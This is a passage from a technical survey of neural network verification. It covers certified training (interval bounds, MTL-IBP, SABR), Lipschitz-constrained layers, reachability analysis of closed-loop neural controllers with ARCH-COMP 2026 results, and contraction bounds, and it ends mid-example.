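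Goubault and Putot's small classifier gives the scores 2 and 0 at the input (1, 0), so its loss there is 0.13. If each coordinate may shift by up to 0.3, the worst-case scores from interval bounds are 0.8 and 1.2, with a loss of 0.91. The worst input that actually exists, (0.7, 0.3), has a loss of only 0.37. Gradient descent can lower the 0.91 by making the classifier more robust or by making the bounds tighter. (Bounding the difference between the scores directly would close the gap in this small network, but not in deeper ones.)

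Training at the full radius from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased the radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule with better initial weights and an extra regularisation term.

Researchers judge the result by its standard accuracy and its certified accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout the ball.

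### Why tighter relaxations train worse

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations gave worse training losses, the opposite of what we might expect. They trained the same MNIST network with each of five relaxations, then certified each trained network at radius 0.3 using the relaxation it was trained with. The tightness score in the table measures how much each relaxation could certify on an ordinarily trained network, across a range of radii.

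| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox (intervals for unstable neurons only) | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN with interval ranges | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

The problem lies in the optimisation. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best network for the tighter one certifies at least as many images, but gradient descent doesn't find that network. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss.

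The first is discontinuity. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the output is max(0, x + w) + 1, where training adjusts w. The true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1, and interval bounds give exactly that. CROWN does too while w is negative or zero, because it uses 0 as the lower line. Once w rises above zero, CROWN switches to the line x + w, and its lower bound jumps from 1 down to w, which is close to 0 just after the switch, a drop that the gradient does not reflect.

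The second property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on the weights, and later layers combine these ratios. When the first layer's weights move along a line, the output bounds are ratios of polynomials. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, a formula that Jovanović and colleagues derive shows that the polynomials' degree can be as high as 60,000. Interval bounds remain piecewise linear, so gradient descent has fewer local optima to get stuck in.

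A comparison of five relaxations can't separate these causes, since the relaxations differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues isolated discontinuity better in an experiment that loosened interval bounds by amounts that jumped as the weights changed. They varied the number of jumps but kept the average looseness similar. The MNIST network reached 81.8% certified accuracy with few jumps and 57.0% with very many. A continuous version that was looser throughout reached 80.0%, so a few jumps did less harm than extra looseness. The researchers also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat plain intervals.

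### Mixing the worst-case loss with an attack

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods are built on interval bounds. But training on these bounds alone lowers standard accuracy, because the loss overestimates the worst case and penalizes the network for outputs it could never produce.

An attack errs in the other direction, which suggests combining the two. MTL-IBP, introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), minimises

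α × (worst-case loss from intervals) + (1 − α) × (loss at the attacked input).

In the small classifier, the two losses are 0.91 and 0.37 if the attack finds the worst corner, so α = 0.1 gives a combined loss of 0.43. A related loss, CC-IBP, mixes the margins before calculating the loss and gives 0.41. Raising α gradually shifts training from adversarial to pure interval training.

SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues published in 2023, instead propagates a smaller box around the attacked input. Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst case. This doesn't affect soundness, because a verifier checks the whole ball after training.

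### Current certified accuracy

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark built from six convolutional networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. A radius of 2/255 means every colour value may change by up to 2 of its 255 steps.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
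|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. A timeout counts against certified accuracy even if the network is robust at that image, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images at which the network is robust. At 2/255, that share is between 66.04% and 72.62% for CNN-7 and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide version. The wide network may therefore be more robust, although its certified accuracy is lower.

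Raising certified accuracy much further at 8/255 now requires a better network rather than a better verifier. A perfect verifier would add at most 1.34 percentage points to CNN-7's certified accuracy. For about 20% of the images, the network gives the right label but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample within the radius.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that progress at this radius has stalled. They gave four methods the same tuning budget and compared the best trade-offs each reached between standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, each method, including plain interval training from 2018, achieved some of the best trade-offs overall. At 2/255, SABR was generally best for high standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy by a small margin.

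Some of the apparent progress came from poor tuning of older methods, as Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) had also found in *CTBENCH*. At 2/255, for example, better tuning raised the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, by nearly 6 percentage points over the best published results.

Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they used separate images to choose the settings, the trade-offs were worse in every case. Published accuracies therefore overstate how well these methods do on new images, although each proof is still valid.

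Methods can sometimes be compared using shorter verification runs. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Layers that cannot stretch distances

Another approach is to design the network so that the oldest Lipschitz bound, the product of the layer norms, is at most 1. The certified radius m/(√2L) then becomes m/√2, which can be computed with a single forward pass. A margin of 0.2 certifies a Euclidean radius of 36/255, a common test radius.

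Orthogonal matrices are the usual building block. If WᵀW = I, then ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so W preserves every distance. An ordinary gradient step would destroy this property. Designers therefore let training adjust an unconstrained matrix and compute an orthogonal one from it. Luo and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- The Cayley transform starts from a matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and computes (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹. In two dimensions, B has a single free number b, and the result is a rotation. With b = 2, it is a quarter turn. No finite b gives a half turn, because the transform cannot produce a matrix with eigenvalue −1.
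- The matrix exponential, I + B + ½B² + …, uses the same kind of B. In two dimensions it rotates by b radians, so it can also produce a half turn.
- Björck's method starts from any matrix W of full rank and repeatedly replaces it with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. As long as no singular value starts above 2, each step leaves them all at most 1, so stopping early doesn't invalidate the certificate.

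The activation function matters too. Scaling both layers of the two-neuron ReLU network for |x| down to norm 1 reduces its output to |x|/2. In 2019, Cem Anil and colleagues proposed activations that sort the neurons' values instead, which never increases the distance between two inputs. If the neurons receive x/√2 and −x/√2, the output layer can subtract the smaller value from the larger and divide by √2, which gives exactly |x| with both layers at norm 1.

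Every other component must also stay within the limit, including convolutions, normalisation and residual connections. A residual connection, for example, can average x and φ(x) instead of adding them. *Orthogonium* (2026) presents a software library of such components.

The Lipschitz constraint need not change a classifier's labels, because dividing all the scores by the network's Lipschitz constant leaves their order unchanged. But it shrinks the margins, and small margins certify only small radii. For the certificates to be useful, training has to keep the decision boundary far from the images. This lowers standard accuracy when images of different classes lie close together or when the network is too small to learn such a boundary.

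Some newer designs relax exact orthogonality. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) covers two of them. Almost-orthogonal layers rescale a weight matrix so that its norm is at most 1, and Sandwich layers have weights that automatically satisfy a matrix inequality similar to LipSDP's. In a comparison of six designs in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), Sandwich layers had the best average rank for standard accuracy, 2.0 against 3.4 for orthogonal layers.

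In *LipNeXt* (2026), both standard and certified accuracy improved as 1-Lipschitz networks grew to billions of parameters, which suggests that limited size caused part of the accuracy loss in earlier designs. The paper reports new best results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Its training method updates the orthogonal matrices directly and keeps them orthogonal at every step.

These results use Euclidean balls, so they aren't directly comparable with those for MTL-IBP. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so covering every change of up to 2/255 per value needs a Euclidean radius of about 111/255. Certifying that radius requires a margin of 0.61.

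### Training controllers on sets

A small output set matters at every step for a controller, because uncertainty in the control signal spreads the possible states and so enlarges the input set of the next step. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues penalize the size of the output set during reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a reward. Their method passes the whole set of perturbed inputs through the controller at once and uses a separate gradient for each output in the set, which lets training balance performance against robustness. Verifiers could handle input perturbations up to 9 times larger for these controllers than for those trained with standard reinforcement learning.

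A navigation task in the 2026 ARCH competition, which compares tools for closed loops, measures how much such training speeds up verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple robot that must avoid a square obstacle for 6 seconds and end in a goal region. The robot's controller chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds, 30 times in all. The task has two versions of this controller, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training, and both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

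| Tool | Standard controller | Set-based controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |

CORA verified the set-based controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, which it could verify only by repeatedly splitting the problem. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 640 boxes for the standard controller but only 25 for the set-based one. CORA's developers also work on set-based training, but the advantage appears in all three tools, so it doesn't depend on using CORA as the verifier. The comparison covers a single task with one controller of each kind, and the size of the speed-up could be quite different elsewhere.

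## Reachable sets over time with a network in the loop

In a closed loop, a controller network runs many times, and each action changes the next state it receives. The over-approximation from one step becomes the input set for the next, so any looseness carries forward.

Most benchmark controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold their action constant in between. Reachability tools for such systems repeat four steps:

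1. Start with a set that contains every state the plant could be in when the controller reads it.
2. Enclose the network's outputs over this set, for example with a zonotope or linear bounds.
3. Enclose the plant's motion until the next reading, for all of these states, actions and permitted disturbances.
4. Use the set at the end of the interval as the start of the next round.

Step 3 has to cover the whole interval because a collision can happen between two readings. If every enclosure is sound, the sets together contain every trajectory of the modelled system up to the horizon.

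With learned dynamics in discrete time, step 3 means bounding another network. If the model f predicts the next state and π is the controller, the closed loop is the single function g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound g over a box, which gives a box for the next state, and then repeat from that box. Their example model has the form x + 0.1N(x), where the network N predicts the rate of change.

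*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) also covers models without a feedback controller, where a planner has already fixed the actions and only the state is uncertain. With or without a feedback controller, the result applies to the real system only with a bound on the model's error.

### The wrapping effect

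A tool has to store each set in a chosen shape, and the true set rarely has that shape. Suppose the tool stores boxes, each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees, and the starting set is the square with corners (±1, ±1). One rotation turns the square into a diamond whose corners lie on the axes at distance √2, so the smallest box around it has half-width √2. The next step rotates this box, including the corners that no trajectory can reach.

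The half-width grows by a factor of √2 at every step and reaches 16 after eight. Eight rotations make a full turn, so the true set is the original square again, while the box has 256 times its area. Control engineers call this growth the wrapping effect. It occurs here even though every step is linear and every box is the smallest that contains the previous box after rotation. Plants that oscillate, such as pendulums, rotate sets of positions and velocities in a similar way.

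Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured the looseness on a simulated rover. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons steers the rover, whose state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. They used their own grid-based method and the tool NNV 2.0 to compute the set of states from which the rover could hit an obstacle. They had NNV enclose the set in a new box after every step. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

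Boxing accounts for only part of this difference. When Lin and colleagues ran NNV without the box at every step, the ratio at 1 second fell from 2.4 to 2.0. Without boxing, the number of separate sets grew so fast that they could not extend the analysis much beyond 1 second.

### The link between state and action

Looseness also arises when a tool treats the action as independent of the state. Take the plant ẋ = u with a reading every half second, and a controller with two ReLU neurons:

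u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x).

This network computes the action u = −x. Holding the action for half a second moves the state to x + 0.5u = 0.5x, so the distance to zero halves with each reading. Starting from [−1, 1], the state is within 0.001 of zero after ten readings.

Interval bounds give the correct range [−1, 1] for the action, but then place the next state in [−1, 1] + 0.5 × [−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5]. The upper end combines x = 1 with u = 1, which the network outputs only at x = −1. The interval grows by half at every reading and reaches [−57.7, 57.7] after ten readings, even though the controller brings every state closer to zero.

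Linear bounds keep part of the link. For x between −r and r, parallel lines around the two ReLUs give

−x − 0.5r ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.5r.

Substituting this into x + 0.5u shows that the next state is within 0.25r of 0.5x, so it lies between −0.75r and 0.75r. The bound now shrinks by a quarter at each reading and falls to ±0.056 after ten readings. This is still far above the true value of 0.001, but it correctly shows that the state approaches zero.

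### Taylor models and CROWN-Reach

Real plants usually follow nonlinear differential equations with no exact solution formula. A Taylor model encloses the solution in a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. The polynomial is a function of the starting state and time, so the model still shows how the later state depends on the starting state.

Tools build the polynomial by Picard iteration. For the plant ẋ = −x, every solution satisfies

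x(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds.

Inserting the constant x₀ for x(s) gives x₀ − x₀t, and inserting that result gives x₀ − x₀t + x₀t²/2. Suppose we use the simpler polynomial x₀(1 − t), for x₀ between −1 and 1 and t up to 0.1. We guess a remainder, say [−0.01, 0.01], and insert the polynomial plus this interval on the right-hand side. The result differs from x₀(1 − t) by at most 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006, which is within the guess. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true solution stays within the guessed remainder of the polynomial. If the result had been outside the guess, the tool would have tried a larger one.

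Repeating the calculation with the smaller remainder tightens it towards 0.0056. The polynomial's actual error is at most 0.0048.

If a network's lower and upper linear bounds have the same slope, together they form a linear function plus an interval, which is a Taylor model of degree one. Shen and Chou use this to connect the network analysis to the plant analysis. They force CROWN's lower and upper bounds to share a slope, express the action in the same variables as the state, and treat it as an extra state that stays constant until the next reading. This preserves the dependence between state and action through the plant's equations.

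CROWN-Reach also combines CROWN and α-CROWN with Taylor models, using the Flow* library. It bounds the network on a GPU and the plant on CPUs, splits the starting set where necessary, and searches for violations by sampling. Published descriptions differ on how it joins the network's linear bounds to the Taylor models. Shen and Chou cite it among tools that typically convert the Taylor model to intervals before bounding the network, which loses the link. Sasaki and colleagues, who include its developers, write that it combines the two symbolically.

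Remainders accumulate even with the link intact. For a quadrotor under a neural controller, Shen and Chou compared their reachable sets with the range of densely sampled trajectories. The median volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times when the horizon was five times as long. These medians exclude runs whose sets became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set into eight parts along the quadrotor's three angles reduced the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets from 42% to 24%. Samples can miss extreme states, so the ratios somewhat overstate how loose the sets are.

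### Polynomial zonotopes in CORA

CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, because the sets that arise are often curved. For example, a robot that drives from the origin at 1 metre per second, with a heading θ between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, will be somewhere on the arc (cos θ, sin θ) after one second. Ordinary zonotopes are convex, and any convex set containing this arc also contains the point (0.88, 0), which is too close to the origin for the robot to be there at that time.

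The polynomial (1 − θ²/2, θ) approximates the arc with an error of at most 0.003 in the first coordinate and 0.021 in the second, so a small box covers the difference. The expression for the heading uses the same θ, which preserves the relation between the robot's position and heading. The bounds on the controller's output at the next state can use that relation.

CORA passes these sets through the network layer by layer and can automatically refine the enclosures of individual neurons. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it begins most benchmarks by simulating random runs. If a run violates the specification, CORA repeats it with sound enclosures, since an ordinary simulation can't prove a violation because of numerical error.

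### Several steps at once, and smaller starting sets

Another way to avoid wrapping is to treat several steps as one function and enclose only its final output. In the rotation example, eight steps together are the identity function, so the box is exact. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, call this symbolic analysis, as opposed to concrete analysis, which computes a new box after each step.

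A problem that covers eight steps contains eight copies of the controller, and an exact solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Akinwande and colleagues therefore divide long horizons into blocks. For 47 steps of a simple car model, they used four blocks of ten steps and one of seven. Shen and Chou compared joint and stepwise bounds over ten steps of a network model with random, untrained weights. Applying CROWN to all the steps together gave slightly tighter bounds than their stepwise method but took about 100 times as long.

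Splitting the starting set reduces every kind of looseness, but using it to control wrapping can take a lot of computation. If we cut the original square into four and rotate each part separately, each box still grows 16-fold. Together the four boxes cover a square with half-width 8.5 instead of 16. To get within 10% of the true half-width, we would need 22,500 parts.

Splitting works better on the errors from enclosing curves and unstable neurons. These errors often shrink faster than the set, and neurons that become stable no longer need relaxing. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, splitting into eight parts cut the volume from 91.9 to 27.6, while the running time rose only from 2 to 5 milliseconds because a graphics processor handled the parts in parallel. In high dimensions, though, even coarse splitting produces many parts. Halving the range of each of 12 state variables gives 4,096 parts.

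### Backward reachability

Backward analysis starts from a goal or an unsafe set and finds the earlier states that lead there. When the system has disturbances, there are two such sets. For example, suppose x′ = 0.5x + w, where x′ is the next state and the disturbance w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is [−0.5, 0.5]. The system must enter the target at the next step from any state in [−0.8, 0.8], whatever the disturbance. It may enter the target from any state in [−1.2, 1.2], since at least one disturbance takes it there.

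Proving that a system reaches its goal requires an under-approximation of the states that must reach the goal, while proving that it avoids danger requires an over-approximation of the states that may reach the unsafe set. Using the wrong set or the wrong kind of approximation would make the proof unsound.

Running a network backwards is difficult because very different inputs can produce the same action. Akinwande and colleagues use mixed-integer programs to over-approximate the states that may reach a target. Each program finds the smallest or largest value of one state variable, subject to the next state lying in the target, and together these bounds form a box. The first box is loose because the encoding has to cover the system's whole operating domain, so they solve again with that box as a smaller domain. On a benchmark with six state variables, this refinement made the box about 200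 times smaller.

To find the states that must reach a target, Akinwande and colleagues sample points from the larger box and keep those whose next states all lie in the target. They fit a box inside the convex hull of these points and then check the whole box with a sound forward analysis, because the samples don't guarantee that every point in it reaches the target.

The FaBRIC strategy uses forward analysis for most of the horizon and backward analysis for the last few steps. The system reaches its goal if the last forward set lies inside the set of states that must reach the goal in the remaining steps. It stays safe if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set contains no state that may reach the unsafe set in the remaining steps.

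This helped on only one of three systems. Forward analysis alone can prove both properties in one run, but FaBRIC needs a run for each. On the car model, which has four state variables and 50 steps, FaBRIC's two runs together were 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than forward analysis. They took about twice as long on the six-variable benchmark and at least five times as long on TORA, an easier benchmark in which a rotating arm steadies a cart on a spring.

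### Hamilton-Jacobi methods

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a value V(x, t) at each point of a grid over the state space, instead of propagating shapes. V(x, t) is the smallest signed distance to the unsafe set along the worst trajectory that starts at x at time t, where distances inside the unsafe set are negative. Wherever V is zero or negative, the worst disturbance can make the system unsafe before the horizon.

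The solver works backwards from the horizon, where V is the distance l(x). At the start of a short time step, V is the smaller of l(x) and the worst value the system can reach by the end of the step. As the step length goes to zero, this rule becomes a partial differential equation. The solver avoids the wrapping effect because it never encloses a set in a box and propagates the box.

A neural controller enters the equation through the possible actions at each state. Lin and colleagues allow for errors in the controller's reading of the state, so one true state can produce many actions. They bound these actions at each grid point with α,β-CROWN, and the solver then uses the worst action within those bounds. On a graphics processor, computing the bounds for the rover took 17 seconds and solving the equation took 10 seconds. Their NNV analysis of the same rover took about 15 minutes on 24 processor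 cores.

In another rover experiment, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories from every grid point, with random errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi method found, because random errors rarely combine in the worst possible way.

The obstacle to wider use is the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. A full quadrotor model has 12 variables, which would require 10²⁴ points. The vehicles Lin and colleagues analysed have three state variables each. Methods that propagate sets can handle many more variables. Shen and Chou computed 100 steps for six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, in 0.2 seconds. Their bounds on the positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of 100,000 samples.

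### Results of ARCH-COMP 2026

The ARCH competition runs all tools on identical hardware but does not rank them. In 2026, four tools took part in the category for neural controllers: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network. The table shows the time each tool took, in seconds, to verify seven of the 12 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
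|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not verified | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | smaller set only |
| Cart-pole | 4 | smaller set only | not verified | not verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not verified | not verified | smaller set only |

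The fourth tool, immrax, has results for five benchmarks. It assumes the controller acts continuously instead of at intervals, so its results aren't directly comparable to those of the other tools.

No tool was fastest on every problem. On the quadrotor, CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the specification only after reducing the starting range of six variables from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which makes the set's volume a trillion times smaller. On the double pendulum, CORA failed, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both succeeded by splitting.

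The cart-pole task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 actions. CORA verified the controller only for a starting set with 40% of the original width in every dimension.

No tool verified docking from the full starting set. A spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit that falls as the distance between them shrinks. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition, though CORA's reachable set also grew out of control over the 40-second horizon. The small starting margin seems to be another reason. At the nearest starting corner, the limit is 0.403 and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396, so even slightly loose bounds break the proof. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities, which leaves a much wider margin.

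Some successful proofs also cover less than the original specification. VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance benchmark, requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to the network's advice. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked only two fixed rules, one in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and one in which the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. JuliaReach checked only the first rule.

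The controllers in these benchmarks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than some networks that verifiers can analyse when there is no control loop. The set of solved problems barely changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them.

### Guarantees without a time limit

All of these computations stop at a finite horizon, but a proof can cover unlimited time if it uses an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. In the example with ẋ = u, linear bounds show that every state in [−1, 1] moves into [−0.75, 0.75] by the next reading. The state moves in a straight line between readings, so it stays in [−1, 1] during the step. The same argument applies to every later step, so checking one step proves that the state never leaves [−1, 1]. Interval bounds cannot prove this because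 they only show that the next state is in [−1.5, 1.5].

To prove that a system also settles at an equilibrium x*, engineers use a Lyapunov function. This is a function V that is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step:

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ x*.

V is often a neural network too. The verifier then has to bound a single expression containing the plant, the controller and two copies of V over a whole region of states. Li and colleagues check such conditions with α,β-CROWN. The verifier no longer has to follow the system through time, but it has to cover every state in the region, which is usually much larger than a benchmark's starting set.

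Near the equilibrium, both sides of the inequality approach zero and no margin remains for loose bounds. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. Their example code checks that

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

This means that V(g(x)) is less than 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. Repeating the step brings V down to about 10⁻⁵ and keeps it there, as long as the state stays in the checked region. So the check proves that the system gets very close to the equilibrium, but proving that it converges to the exact point needs a separate argument.

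The trajectory must also stay in the box where the verifier checked the condition. A state near the edge can leave the box even while V decreases. The usual solution is to claim the guarantee only for a set {x : V(x) ≤ c} that fits inside the box. Trajectories that start in this set stay in it because V can't rise above c. If V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and the verifier checked the box [−1, 1]², the largest such set is the disc of radius 1, and starting states in the box's corners have no guarantee.

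For some systems, control theory already supplies an invariant. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. A theorem prover establishes that any controller following the rule stays safe forever. What remains is to verify that the network always follows it:

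if the state is in the invariant, then the network's action is permitted.

Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² behind another car that drives at constant speed. If it is closing at v m/s and brakes, the gap shrinks by v²/10 metres before the speeds match. The invariant contains every state in which the gap is larger than that. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car needs a gap of more than 10 metres. The rule therefore permits coasting for a second from a gap of 25 metres, which leaves 15, but not from a gap of 15 metres, which leaves only 5.

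The term v² makes this condition nonlinear, but most complete network verifiers accept only linear ones. Teuber and colleagues enclose the nonlinear terms between piecewise linear bounds and give the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they use an exact solver to check the original condition over the surrounding region in which the network is linear. This check keeps the method complete for ReLU networks.

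Teuber and colleagues applied it to collision avoidance networks with 270 ReLU neurons that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each previous advisory has its own network, and they analysed eight of these, leaving out the one for "clear of conflict". For intruders in level flight, they proved that the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe for unlimited time. Each proof took about 20 minutes. They found counterexamples for the other six. In one, the pilot has been advised to climb, the network then advises descending, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, they found counterexamples for the two networks that had been safe against intruders in level flight.

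## Lipschitz and contraction bounds on transition dynamics

We can simulate one trajectory and bound how far every other trajectory can be from it, instead of propagating a shape from step to step. The over-approximation at each time is then a ball around the simulated state, and we only need to compute its radius.

### The error recursion

Suppose a transition map F predicts the next state, and the real next state differs from the prediction by at most e. The error e can cover a disturbance or the inaccuracy of a learned model. Let z be the simulated trajectory, with z(t+1) = F(z(t)), and let x be the real one. If F has Lipschitz constant L, then

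‖x(t+1) − z(t+1)‖ ≤ ‖F(x(t)) − F(z(t))‖ + e ≤ L‖x(t) − z(t)‖ + e.

A radius r that bounds the distance at one step therefore gives a radius for the next:

r(t+1) ≤ L·r(t) + e.

After two steps the bound is L²r(0) + Le + e. After T steps, the errors form a geometric series, and for L ≠ 1

r(T) ≤ Lᵀr(0) + e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1).

The table shows the result for a starting radius of 0.5, an error of 0.01 per step and 20 steps.

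| L | From the starting radius | From the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19.17 | 1.87 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.149 |

If L is below 1, the effect of the starting radius decays to zero and the bound approaches e/(1 − L), which is 0.1 for L = 0.9 and e = 0.01. A state within 0.1 of the simulated trajectory stays within 0.1 at every later step, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1. L only has to hold on a region that contains the whole tube, so a local Lipschitz constant is enough.

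When a controller chooses the action from the state, L must describe the closed loop. Take the plant x′ = 2x + u with the controller u = −1.5x. The plant alone doubles distances, but the closed loop is x′ = 0.5x, which halves them. Adding separate Lipschitz constants for the plant and the controller would give 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, because the constants are nonnegative and cannot cancel.

### From Grönwall's inequality to the logarithmic norm

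A plant in continuous time follows ẋ = f(x). If f has Lipschitz constant L and the real velocity differs from f(x) by at most d, Grönwall's inequality gives

r(t) ≤ exp(Lt)·r(0) + (d/L)(exp(Lt) − 1).

This bound always grows with time, because L is positive unless f is constant. For ẋ = −x, L is 1, so the bound after five seconds is about 148 for two trajectories that start 1 apart. Their true distance is exp(−5), or about 0.0067. The Lipschitz constant measures how much two velocities differ, but not whether the difference pushes the states together or apart.

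The logarithmic norm, or matrix measure, keeps this sign. Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced it in the late 1950s to bound errors in numerical solutions of differential equations. For a matrix A it is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to zero.

If A is the Jacobian of f, then I + hA describes what a short time h does to a small displacement, and μ(A) is the fastest rate at which any displacement can grow. For ẋ = −x, the displacement shrinks by the factor 1 − h, so μ = −1. The common norms have simple formulas:

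- In the maximum norm, μ(A) is the largest value over all rows of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries.
- In the ℓ₁ norm, it is the same calculation with columns instead of rows.
- In the Euclidean norm, it is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, as *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) notes.

Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, state the resulting bound on trajectories. Suppose the Jacobian J(x) satisfies μ(J(x)) ≤ c throughout a region. If every trajectory that starts on the line segment between two states stays in the region until time t, then the distance between the trajectories from the two states is at most exp(ct) times their starting distance. This holds because each small piece of the segment grows at an exponential rate of at most c as it moves, so the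 segment's total length does too, and the distance between its ends cannot exceed its length.

If the velocity error is d, we can replace L with c in Grönwall's formula. If c is negative, the system is contracting, and the radius approaches d/|c|. The logarithmic norm never exceeds the ordinary matrix norm, so this bound is at least as tight as Grönwall's.

Contraction doesn't require an equilibrium. All trajectories of ẋ = −x + sin t approach each other at the rate exp(−t) and settle into a common oscillation. For tracking a moving target, contraction can be more useful than a Lyapunov function, which usually measures distance from a known equilibrium.

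### Choosing the metric

Whether a system contracts can depend on how we measure distance. The 45-degree rotation from the previous section has a gain of √2 in the maximum norm, which is the factor by which the boxes there grew at each step. Its gain in the Euclidean norm is 1, so a disc would not grow.

Rescaling a coordinate can have a larger effect. Consider the linear map

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂′ = 0.5x₂.

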